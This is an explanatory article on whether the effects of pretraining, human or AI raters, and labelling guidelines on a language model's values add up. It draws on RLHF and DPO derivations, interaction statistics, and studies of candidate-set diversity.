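# Why pretraining, rater and guideline effects on model values are not additive

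## How pretraining, raters and guidelines each enter a model's training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of the questions people ask these models have no purely factual answer, such as whether a country should take in more immigrants or whether the state should restrict abortion. A model's answers tend to support a position, oppose it or stay neutral, and the normative stances these answers express are its *model values*.

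A model learns its values in training. Training draws on the text from which the model first learned language, the judgement of *raters* (the people or AI models who compare the model's responses), and *guidelines* (the developer's written instructions to raters on what counts as a better response). These sources enter training at different stages, some of them more than once, so the order of the steps matters.

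### From raw text to assistant

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, is a convenient example of the sequence because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step in detail.

In pretraining, the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token across a broad sample of internet text. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to help anyone. It learns many points of view from the text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to learn about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers. The later steps select from this range of views and use far less compute. Ouyang and colleagues put GPT-3's pretraining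 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days (each is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day), compared with 4.9 for the next step and 60 for the last one.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues training on example prompts paired with good responses. About 40 contractors, hired by OpenAI through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the responses for a training set of roughly 13,000 prompts.

The SFT model then answers a further set of prompts several times each. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ. The answers to one prompt that a rater compares form the *candidate set*. Two candidates are enough, but Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors between four and nine, since ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs from a single reading of the prompt. The contractors ranked the candidates using guidelines that changed over the project. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when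 labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Two contractors who saw the same comparison agreed about 73% of the time, and OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one contractor to save money.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

Rankings exist only for responses that somebody has read, so the developer needs a way to score new ones. The usual tool is the *reward model*, a network that takes in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and puts out a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry devised in 1952 for paired comparisons:

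$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two responses to the same prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$. The reward measures how good a response is by the raters' standard, and the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when $A$'s reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

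Rafailov and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences, because these depend only on the differences between rewards. The comparisons therefore show which responses in a candidate set did better, but not whether the set as a whole was good or bad.

Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of raters they weren't trained on. They split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of the others. Raters agree with one another only 73% of the time, so neither figure leaves much room for improvement.

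### Optimising the model against the reward

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The network in training, which specialists call the policy and write as $\pi$, starts as a copy of the SFT model. The algorithm also charges it a penalty for drifting away from that starting point, partly because the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those that the raters judged. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For this trade-off between reward and drift, Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum:

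$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model and $Z(x)$ only rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies the SFT model's probability for a response by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the SFT model gives some answer 1% of the time, and this answer's reward is exactly $\beta$ higher than every other answer's. After ideal optimisation, the model gives it about 2.7% of the time. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the result still depends on the SFT model.

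*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a shortcut to the same target. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

They then put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. This leaves an objective that trains the language model directly by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the SFT model. The developer trains no separate reward model and runs no reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Training still depends on the raters' comparisons and the candidate responses they compared.

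### Where the three sources come in

Pretraining enters this sequence at three points. First, the pretrained network, after SFT, generates the candidates that raters choose from. Second, the reward model also starts from a pretrained network, commonly the SFT model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Third, reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from it.

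The reward model and the policy need not start from the same pretrained network. Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, so the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, learned from a reward model built from a different pretrained network. Pretraining also entered the InstructGPT recipe through a step that other recipes lack. To keep the models from getting worse at standard language tasks, OpenAI mixed original pretraining text back in during reinforcement learning, with eight passages for every training episode.

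DPO uses one pretrained network as both the reward model and the policy. It can also bring in the influence of a second pretrained model, because developers often reuse public preference datasets whose candidate responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses, so that the reference model at least resembles the one that generated the candidates.

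Raters contributed directly to InstructGPT's training only by writing the SFT demonstrations and ranking candidate outputs. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored every output by extrapolating from the earlier rankings.

In the 2022 recipe, the guidelines affect the model only through what raters do after reading them, since no algorithm processes their text. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with one fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions led to this. The instructions encouraged contractors to reward epistemic humility, so contractors may have favoured responses that hedged, and the reward model may have picked up the pattern. The researchers did not retrain with other instructions to check this.

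Before hiring raters, OpenAI's researchers labelled sensitive content and ranked responses themselves, then favoured candidates who agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. The people who wrote the guidelines therefore also shaped the *rater pool*, the group whose comparisons become training data. If the finished model reflects the guidelines' priorities, that alone doesn't show whether the raters were following the guidelines or already held those priorities.

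### Measuring model values

To attribute values to a source one needs a way of measuring them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, supply one that suits the purpose, and they used it to follow models through SFT and preference training. They distinguish value-laden prompts, which call for a normative judgement ("Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"), from factual ones (what the current immigration rate is). A response to a value-laden prompt can support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic, and a model's value on a topic $T$ is its average distribution over these stances:

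$$v_\theta(T) = \big(\bar p_{\text{support}},\; \bar p_{\text{neutral}},\; \bar p_{\text{oppose}}\big)$$

Each $\bar p$ is the probability of one stance, averaged over the model $\theta$'s responses to all the prompts on the topic. The probability of each stance is estimated separately for every response. A result of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) on immigration would describe a model that is mostly neutral but leans towards support when it takes a side.

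The prompts came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues rewrote declarative statements as questions, sorted the questions into 11 topics and kept 50 for each, 550 in total. Each model answered every question five times, in at most 256 tokens. GPT-4o then classified the stance of each answer, and its probabilities for the three labels went into the average. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

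The neutral label is the measure's weak spot, because a model that declines to discuss abortion can get the same score as one that carefully sets out both sides. Hardly anyone who writes guidelines would regard these as the same behaviour. If one set of guidelines led raters to reward refusals and another led them to reward balanced overviews, both could raise the neutrality score, and the measure would miss most of the difference between the two sets.

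### "Who are we aligning to?"

Researchers often spoke of aligning models with "human values". In the discussion section of the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues tried to say more exactly who or what was responsible for their own model's values. They first named the contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia and disagreed with one another on many examples. They then named themselves, because they had written the labelling instructions and answered the contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They left for further study how much different instructions would have changed the outcome.

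OpenAI's customers rated nothing, but they supplied about 26,600 of the 33,200 prompts used to train the reward model. They weren't representative of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI picked users from a waitlist that started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards the employees' networks. Prompts determine which comparisons raters make, and few of these prompts had much to do with values. The researchers labelled 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgement. Much of what InstructGPT learned about contested questions must therefore have come from comparisons on other subjects, or from pretraining.

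They also include pretraining, describing the finished model's behaviour as "a function" of the pretrained network and the text it was trained on, the examples and comparisons people supplied later, and the training method. The wording doesn't specify the kind of function, which could be a sum or something else.

A training step's share of the compute does not measure its influence on a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement that preceded the InstructGPT paper, reports that the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and suggests that it mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Yet raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Judged by rater preference, the later training changed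 behaviour more than making the model over a hundred times larger did.

### AI raters and written specifications

Since 2022 developers have handed much of the raters' work to AI models, and guidelines have grown into long public documents. Bhatia and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets are often synthetic, with scores from an off-the-shelf reward model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" describing the character and priorities it wants its model Claude to have. Fortune (2026) reported that under Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model critiques and revises its own responses by such principles during training, so human feedback is no longer the only guide. Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to rank possible responses, and can use the rankings to train later versions.

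An AI rater's own pretraining affects how it interprets the guidelines, and AI raters can disagree over the same text much as contractors do. When Claude is the rater, whatever shaped an earlier Claude can influence a later one through the rankings. The guidelines now also enter training as text, without depending on raters, because Anthropic has Claude write training material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution.

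OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation, written mainly for human readers. It also says that no single method teaches all of the spec and that models may generalise in unintended ways. OpenAI usually writes the spec to be zero to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and revises it partly in response to problems staff notice in those models, so the models also influence the guidelines.

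Bhatia and colleagues track model values step by step through post-training, but leave separating pretraining's effect from the rest to future work. This leaves open the general question of whether anyone can divide a model's values among its pretraining text, its raters and their guidelines, so that each source gets a definite share and the shares add up to the whole.

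## What it means for three effects to be additive

Dividing a model's values into shares that add up to the whole assumes that the effects behind those shares add up too. Let $y(b,p,g)$ be the outcome of training with base model $b$, rater pool $p$ and guidelines $g$. It might be the percentage of answers about immigration that favour admitting more people. The three effects are *additive* if

$$y(b,p,g) = m + \alpha_b + \rho_p + \gamma_g$$

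Here $m$ is a starting level, and each other term depends on only one factor. Swapping one rater pool for another therefore shifts the outcome by the same amount, whatever the base model and guidelines.

With two options per factor, there are eight possible models. If the effects are additive, a developer needs to train only a starting model and three others that each change one factor. The developer can then predict the values of the remaining four by adding the effects of those changes to the starting model's values.

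### Interactions and main effects

An *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes when another factor changes. For two factors with two settings each, it is a difference of differences:

$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}) = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

If the first subscript stands for the rater pool and the second for the base model, each bracket is the effect of changing the pool for one of the two base models. Additivity requires $I = 0$.

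VanderWeele and Knol (2014) work through an example in *A Tutorial on Interaction* using data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.95% for smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% for exposed non-smokers and 4.5% for exposed smokers. Smoking alone added 0.84 percentage points and asbestos alone added 0.56, so additivity predicts a risk of 1.51% for people with both. The actual risk was 2.99 points higher, and this difference is the interaction.

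The formula gives the same 2.99 points for how much asbestos changes the effect of smoking and how much smoking changes the effect of asbestos. These points therefore belong to the combination, and the data give no basis for assigning them to either factor. Calculating shares that add up to 100% requires some convention for splitting them.

Three factors can produce four interactions, one for each pair plus a three-way interaction, which is how much the interaction between two factors changes when the third factor changes. The additive formula holds only if all four are zero.

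A *main effect* is the effect of a factor averaged over the settings of the other factors in a study. In the lung cancer data, smoking added 0.84 points in people without asbestos exposure and 3.83 in people with it, so its main effect is about 2.3 points if the two groups are weighted equally. The average changes if a study includes different settings or weights them differently. VanderWeele and Knol use the term in another sense, for the coefficients of a regression with an interaction term. There it means the effect of one factor when the other is absent, so the main effect of smoking is 0.84 points.

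### What reward training does to the odds

Additivity is most likely to hold in reward training, because the optimal balance between reward and drift from the starting model has an exact formula, given by Rafailov and colleagues. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the model it starts from, and suppose for now that supervised fine-tuning is the same for every model under comparison.

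The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training therefore tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation. Its $\beta$ multiplies the reward in the solution, so a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. It is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used by Rafailov and colleagues, which divides the reward.

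The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version of it. It starts from the answer:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $Z_x$ is the earlier $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward, as DPO does, gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \log Z_x\right]$$

When we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_{\text{base}}$ cancel and leave

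$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log Z_x - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)\right]$$

$Z_x$ does not depend on $\pi$, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_r$. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so the final probability of a response is proportional to its base probability times $e^{\beta r}$.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The paper also shows that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, and the starting model's probabilities no longer affect the optimum.

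Now sort all responses to a prompt into two kinds: those that take a given stance, with reward $r_S$, and those that don't, with reward $r_N$. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the starting model takes the stance and $p$ the probability after training. Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for the other removes $Z_x$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\beta(r_S - r_N)}$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and its natural logarithm is the *log-odds*. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 5% has −2.94 and 95% has +2.94. In logarithms the formula becomes a sum:

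$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta(r_S - r_N)$$

The base model supplies the first term and the reward supplies the second, so on the log-odds scale the two effects add.

Effects that add in log-odds don't add in percentages. A reward that adds 2 to the log-odds takes a model from 5% to 28%, from 50% to 88%, or from 95% to 99%, so the gain is 23, 38 or 4 points depending on where the model started. A developer who measured only the percentages would conclude that the reward worked well on one model and hardly at all on another.

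Even on the log-odds scale, the sum depends on conditions that real training may not meet. One is that all responses of a kind earn the same reward. If some supporting answers are careful and others are rants, the second term becomes

$$\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\,[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{stance}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\,[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{no stance}]}$$

These are averages over the starting model's own responses. If two base models took the stance equally often, but one did so mostly in careful answers and the other mostly in rants, training them with the same reward function would lead them to take it at different rates.

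A more serious condition is that the reward must not depend on the base model. Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and analyse only the optimisation against it. But Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on identical preference data scored words differently depending on which pretrained network they started from. The reward term then depends on the base model, so the log-odds no longer split into one part from pretraining and another from feedback.

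The formula also describes an ideal. Korbak and colleagues point out that a network of a given design may be unable to represent the optimum. They add that the formula doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in RLHF experiments.

Even if all these conditions held, the formula would separate only the base model from everything else. The rater pool and the guidelines both act through $r_S - r_N$, and the derivation doesn't imply that their effects on this difference are additive.

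### Additive on which scale?

Whether effects add depends on the scale used to measure them, and not only in machine learning. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100-kilometre drive. Going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes for a driver who was doing 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes for one who was doing 60, so the two increases are equal when measured as speed but unequal when measured as travel time.

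Whether effects are additive depends on the scale used to measure them, especially when the outcome is a percentage. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) describes a hypothetical experiment in which the success rate is 60% with no treatment, 80% with the first treatment and 30% with the second. The second treatment alone lowers the rate by 30 percentage points, so if there is no interaction on that scale, the rate with both treatments should be 50%. The second treatment also halves the rate, so if there is no interaction in ratios, the rate with both should be 40%. On the log-odds scale, it should be about 53%. With enough data, an observed rate of 50% would be perfectly additive in percentage points but a statistically significant interaction in log-odds.

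The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale. In the lung cancer data, the interaction is positive in percentage points, because the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In log-odds it is negative. Smoking alone multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.71 and asbestos alone by 6.13, so if the effects were additive in log-odds, having both would multiply the odds by about 53. The actual figure is 42.79.

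VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome, there is always an interaction on some scale, because their effects can't be both additive in percentage points and multiplicative in risk ratios. Saying that pretraining and rater effects "interact" therefore means little more than that both have an effect, unless we name the scale and give a reason for choosing it.

There are reasonable arguments for both scales. The percentage of answers that take a stance reflects how often users see one, and it is also what Bhatia and colleagues measure. VanderWeele and Knol defend absolute differences in medicine on similar grounds. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. It multiplies the rate by 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second, which matters to a doctor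 who has only 100 doses.

Log-odds are closer than percentages to what reward training changes, and they have no floor or ceiling. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, a paper on whether two drugs reinforce each other, recommends using log-odds by default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The same advice suits studies of model values, because in percentages alone, a floor at 0% can look like a difference in how models learn.

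### Interactions that no change of scale removes

Some interactions don't depend on this choice. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) considers experiments that measure the probability of a correct response, where the researcher knows only that a higher probability reflects more of something underneath, such as stored information. It shows that only *crossover* interactions, where the order of the results for one factor depends on the setting of the other, support a firm conclusion in that situation.

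A change of scale that keeps higher values higher can stretch or squeeze the gaps between results but can't reorder them. If a treatment raises the outcome from 15% to 61% in one group and lowers it from 85% to 79% in another, it still raises the first and lowers the second in log-odds, in logarithms or on any other increasing scale. The treatment's effect therefore always differs between the groups, so the effects of treatment and group are not additive on any of these scales.

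When all the effects are in the same direction, an increasing transformation of the scale can make them equal. Taking logarithms does this for the drug that takes one group from 2% to 5% and the other from 4% to 10%. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions *removable*. A removable interaction can still matter in practice (the doctor with 100 doses should treat the second group), but it is weak evidence about the underlying process.

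VanderWeele and Knol cite a breast cancer trial as a real example of a treatment effect that reverses between groups. Patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels were more often disease-free at three years on the therapy without tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better on the therapy that included it. A single statement about the effect of tamoxifen would therefore not have served all the patients.

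A single plot may not show a crossover. Results usually appear as two lines, with one factor on the horizontal axis and a line for each setting of the other. The lines may cross when one factor is on the axis but not when the other is. Loftus counts a crossing in either plot, so both are worth drawing.

### Eight models with invented numbers

A small example brings these points together. All its numbers are invented. The outcome is the percentage of a model's answers that take a particular stance, and the final result follows one rule:

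$$\text{final log-odds} = \text{base log-odds} + \text{coverage} \times \text{leaning}$$

*Coverage* is the chance that a set of four candidate responses includes some that take the stance and some that don't, so that raters can choose between them. *Leaning* is the direction and strength of the raters' preference for the stance after they have read the guidelines. The product of coverage and leaning replaces $\beta(r_S - r_N)$ in the reward-training formula.

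Base A takes the stance in 5% of its answers before reward training and has a coverage of 0.185. Base B takes it in 50% and has a coverage of 0.875. There are two rater pools and two sets of guidelines, one vague and one specific.

| | Vague, pool 1 | Vague, pool 2 | Specific, pool 1 | Specific, pool 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | −2 | +2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Base A, final % | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
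| Base B, final % | 15 | 85 | 61 | 79 |

For base B with the vague guideline and pool 1, the log-odds are 0 + 0.875 × (−2) = −1.75, a probability of 15%. For base A, they are −2.94 + 0.185 × (−2) = −3.31, or 4%.

Under the vague guideline, changing the rater pool moves base A by 3 points, from 4% to 7%, and base B by 70, so the interaction between pool and base model is 67 points. The percentage scale accounts for only part of it. If coverage were 1 for both models, the same change of pool would add 4 to the log-odds of each, moving A by 27 points and B by 76. With the coverage values in the example, it adds 0.74 to A's log-odds and 3.5 to B's, so switching to log-odds doesn't restore additivity. Some other increasing scale would restore it, because pool 2 raises the result on both models and B stays above A with either pool. But that scale would have to make the step from 4% to 7% as large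 as the step from 15% to 85%, and it is hard to think of a reason to use it except to remove the interaction.

By contrast, on base B, the specific guideline raises pool 1's result from 15% to 61% and lowers pool 2's from 85% to 79%. Because the effect changes sign, no change of scale removes this interaction. The lines in a plot of these results cross if the pools are on the horizontal axis, but not if the guidelines are, because pool 2's result is higher than pool 1's under both guidelines.

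Base A has a smaller version of the same reversal, since pool 1 goes from 4% to 5% and pool 2 from 7% to 6%. A real study would probably miss it. Bhatia and colleagues collect 250 answers per topic, and if those answers are independent, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A researcher who tested only base A might well report that guidelines and rater pools don't affect this stance, which would be nearly right for that model.

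The table's main effects are poor summaries of the individual effects they average. Changing from pool 1 to pool 2 raises the outcome by 23 points on average, but the four separate effects are 3, 1, 70 and 18. The specific guideline adds 10 points on average, but its separate effects are +1, −1, +46 and −6.

Adding up the effects of single changes predicts the result no better. Base A with the vague guideline and pool 1 starts at 4%. Changing only the base model adds 11 points, changing only the pool adds 3, and changing only the guideline adds 1. If the effects were additive, changing all three would give 19%, but the rule behind the table gives 79%.

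## Raters choose only among responses a model has produced

The coverage values in that example, 0.185 for base A and 0.875 for base B, result from how developers build candidate sets. A rater can express a preference between two kinds of answer only if the set contains both. If all four answers about immigration are neutral, a rater who wants the model to favour admitting more people still has to pick one, and will choose by length, tone or accuracy. The reward model then learns about those qualities rather than immigration.

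*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Some users want a chatbot to answer "I'm struggling with a loss" with comfort from their faith, and others want a secular reply. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, both groups choose among secular ones, and their choices don't show that they disagree.

### How often four samples differ

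Suppose a model takes a stance on some prompt with probability $p$, and a rater compares four independent answers. All four take the stance with probability $p^4$, and none does with probability $(1-p)^4$. In every other case the set is mixed, so the chance that the rater has a choice is

$$C(p) = 1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

For a model with $p = 0.05$, there is an 81.5% chance that none of the four answers takes the stance and a negligible chance that all four do, so raters can choose between answers that take it and answers that don't in only 18.5% of sets. For a model with $p = 0.5$, each of the two uniform outcomes has a probability of 6.25%, so raters have that choice in 87.5% of sets. The formula is symmetric, so a model that takes the stance 95% of the time also gives raters who dislike it a choice in only 18.5% of sets.

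Larger sets are more likely to be mixed, but the chance rises slowly. OpenAI's contractors ranked at most nine candidates at a time for InstructGPT, and with $p = 0.05$ a set of nine is mixed 37% of the time. It would take 41 candidates to match the second model's 87.5%.

The formula describes a single prompt, but a model's rate can vary across prompts. A model that takes a stance in 5% of its answers might always take it on one prompt in twenty and never on the others, in which case its coverage would be zero. Because $C(p)$ is concave, uneven rates can only lower average coverage, so a model with an overall rate of 5% can reach at most 18.5%.

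The worked table uses $C(p)$ as a multiplier, which is a simplification because it assumes that a model with a fifth as many mixed sets moves a fifth as far. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula would recover the raters' full leaning however rare the mixed sets were, and their rarity would only make the estimate noisier. Real datasets are finite and training stops early, so a rare contrast probably has a weaker effect, but not necessarily in proportion to its rarity.

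### The theory of coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, worked out how well a pretrained model must cover good responses for later selection to succeed. They analysed best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a developer draws $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Their *coverage profile* compares the pretrained model $\hat\pi$ with a target distribution $\pi$ of the responses one would like to get:

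$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the probability that a response $y$ drawn from the target is at least $N$ times rarer under the model than under the target. A lower value is better, the opposite of $C(p)$.

If all the answers that take a stance count as one response, and the target takes the stance in 50% of answers and the model in 5%, the ratio is 10, so the coverage profile is 0.5 for every $N$ up to 10 and zero above that. If the model takes the stance in only 0.1% of answers, the ratio is 500, and the profile stays at 0.5 until $N$ passes 500. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of samples is proportional to $N$, best-of-$N$ falls short of the target's reward by an amount of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$, so good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this kind of selection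 to come close to the target's reward.

The theory also connects coverage to the pretraining text. Chen and colleagues assume that the text contains good responses at a reasonable rate, and see little hope of good coverage if it doesn't. Under this assumption, they show that learning to predict the next token tends to produce a model that covers whatever the text covers. Prediction loss, the usual measure of success in pretraining, is a poor guide to coverage. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Two base models with equally good loss could therefore give raters quite different choices.

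The setting is narrower than preference training. Rewards are 0 or 1 for success at a task, and the profile concerns complete responses, so two answers that take the same stance in different words count as different. Chen and colleagues leave a meaning-based version to future work and say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning, as opposed to best-of-$N$, are not known. The profile is also an average over the target's responses, so a stance that the target takes 2% of the time can add at most 0.02 to it, even if the model never takes that stance. A loss of 0.02 is small on a reasoning task, but raters who hold the stance could never choose it.

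### What people prefer and what models offer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often ordinary candidate sets lack values that people care about. They combined a survey of 15,000 people with a test of 21 language models. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast, and chose one of four answers to each. Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers. For three of them, the researchers prompted the model to express different values, then selected one answer for each end of a value dimension and one balanced answer. The fourth was the model's default reply.

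The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy and tolerance. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5, and the traditional or survival answer 0. A participant's score on each dimension was the average across their choices.

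In every country the participants' scores spread widely over both dimensions, but the models' scores did not. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational, or more self-expressive, than the balanced answer. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' hand labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side.

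Zhang and colleagues report that the models' responses align with only 41% of human preference scores. This is the share of people who, on both dimensions, scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model. The figure compares average profiles, so it doesn't mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

It also leaves out every case where a participant chose the default Llama reply. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The default may have been popular because the model had not been asked to express a value in it. The researchers excluded it because it usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expression answer, which gave that side two of the four options. With the default included, the scores shift towards self-expression, but a sizeable share of participants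 in each country still prefers survival values.

More important for preference data, a set of four ordinary samples included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged over the models. If a model gave such answers at the same rate on every prompt, those rates would be about 4% and 9%, since the chance of at least one in four is $1-(1-p)^4$. The real rates are probably higher because they vary between prompts and models. Still, the invented 5% for base A was not extreme.

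Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, did not reliably widen the range of values. Language mattered more, as the models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese as in English, though less strongly, while in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. The same model can therefore give Hindi-speaking raters a different set of choices from English-speaking raters.

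Changing the instruction made the largest difference. The researchers asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. Coverage of traditional answers rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival answers from 30% to 53%. They call this *negatively correlated sampling*, because one type of answer in the set makes another of the same type less likely. The models could already write the missing answers but rarely did so by default.

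### The same preference with different candidates

Zhang and colleagues then tested how these differences affect training. They built three datasets from 5,463 training prompts in PRISM, the collection Bhatia and colleagues drew their questions from. The first had four independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each prompt. The second kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. The third had four diverse answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote together. GPT-4o acted as the rater with a single fixed aim, such as picking the most traditional of the four answers.

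Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then learned from each dataset by four methods: ten examples placed in the prompt, SFT on the chosen answers, DPO, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared each adapted model's answers to new prompts with those of the original model. Answers from the three methods that retrain the model won about half of these comparisons, roughly chance, when the candidates were sampled independently, and around 70–90% when the candidates were diverse.

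The diverse sets also helped models learn secular-rational and self-expression values, which ordinary answers already express. When every answer in a set is secular, a rater who prefers secular answers can't show that preference by choosing among them either, just as $C(p)$ is equally low at 5% and 95%.

This is an interaction in the sense of the previous section, because the rater's preference had almost no effect with one kind of candidate set and a large effect with the other, while the simulated rater, prompts, training methods and models stayed the same. The result can't be attributed to pretraining alone, however, because Llama 3.3 70B had already gone through Meta's own fine-tuning and preference training when it wrote the candidates. Its narrow default range may come as much from earlier raters and guidelines as from its pretraining text.

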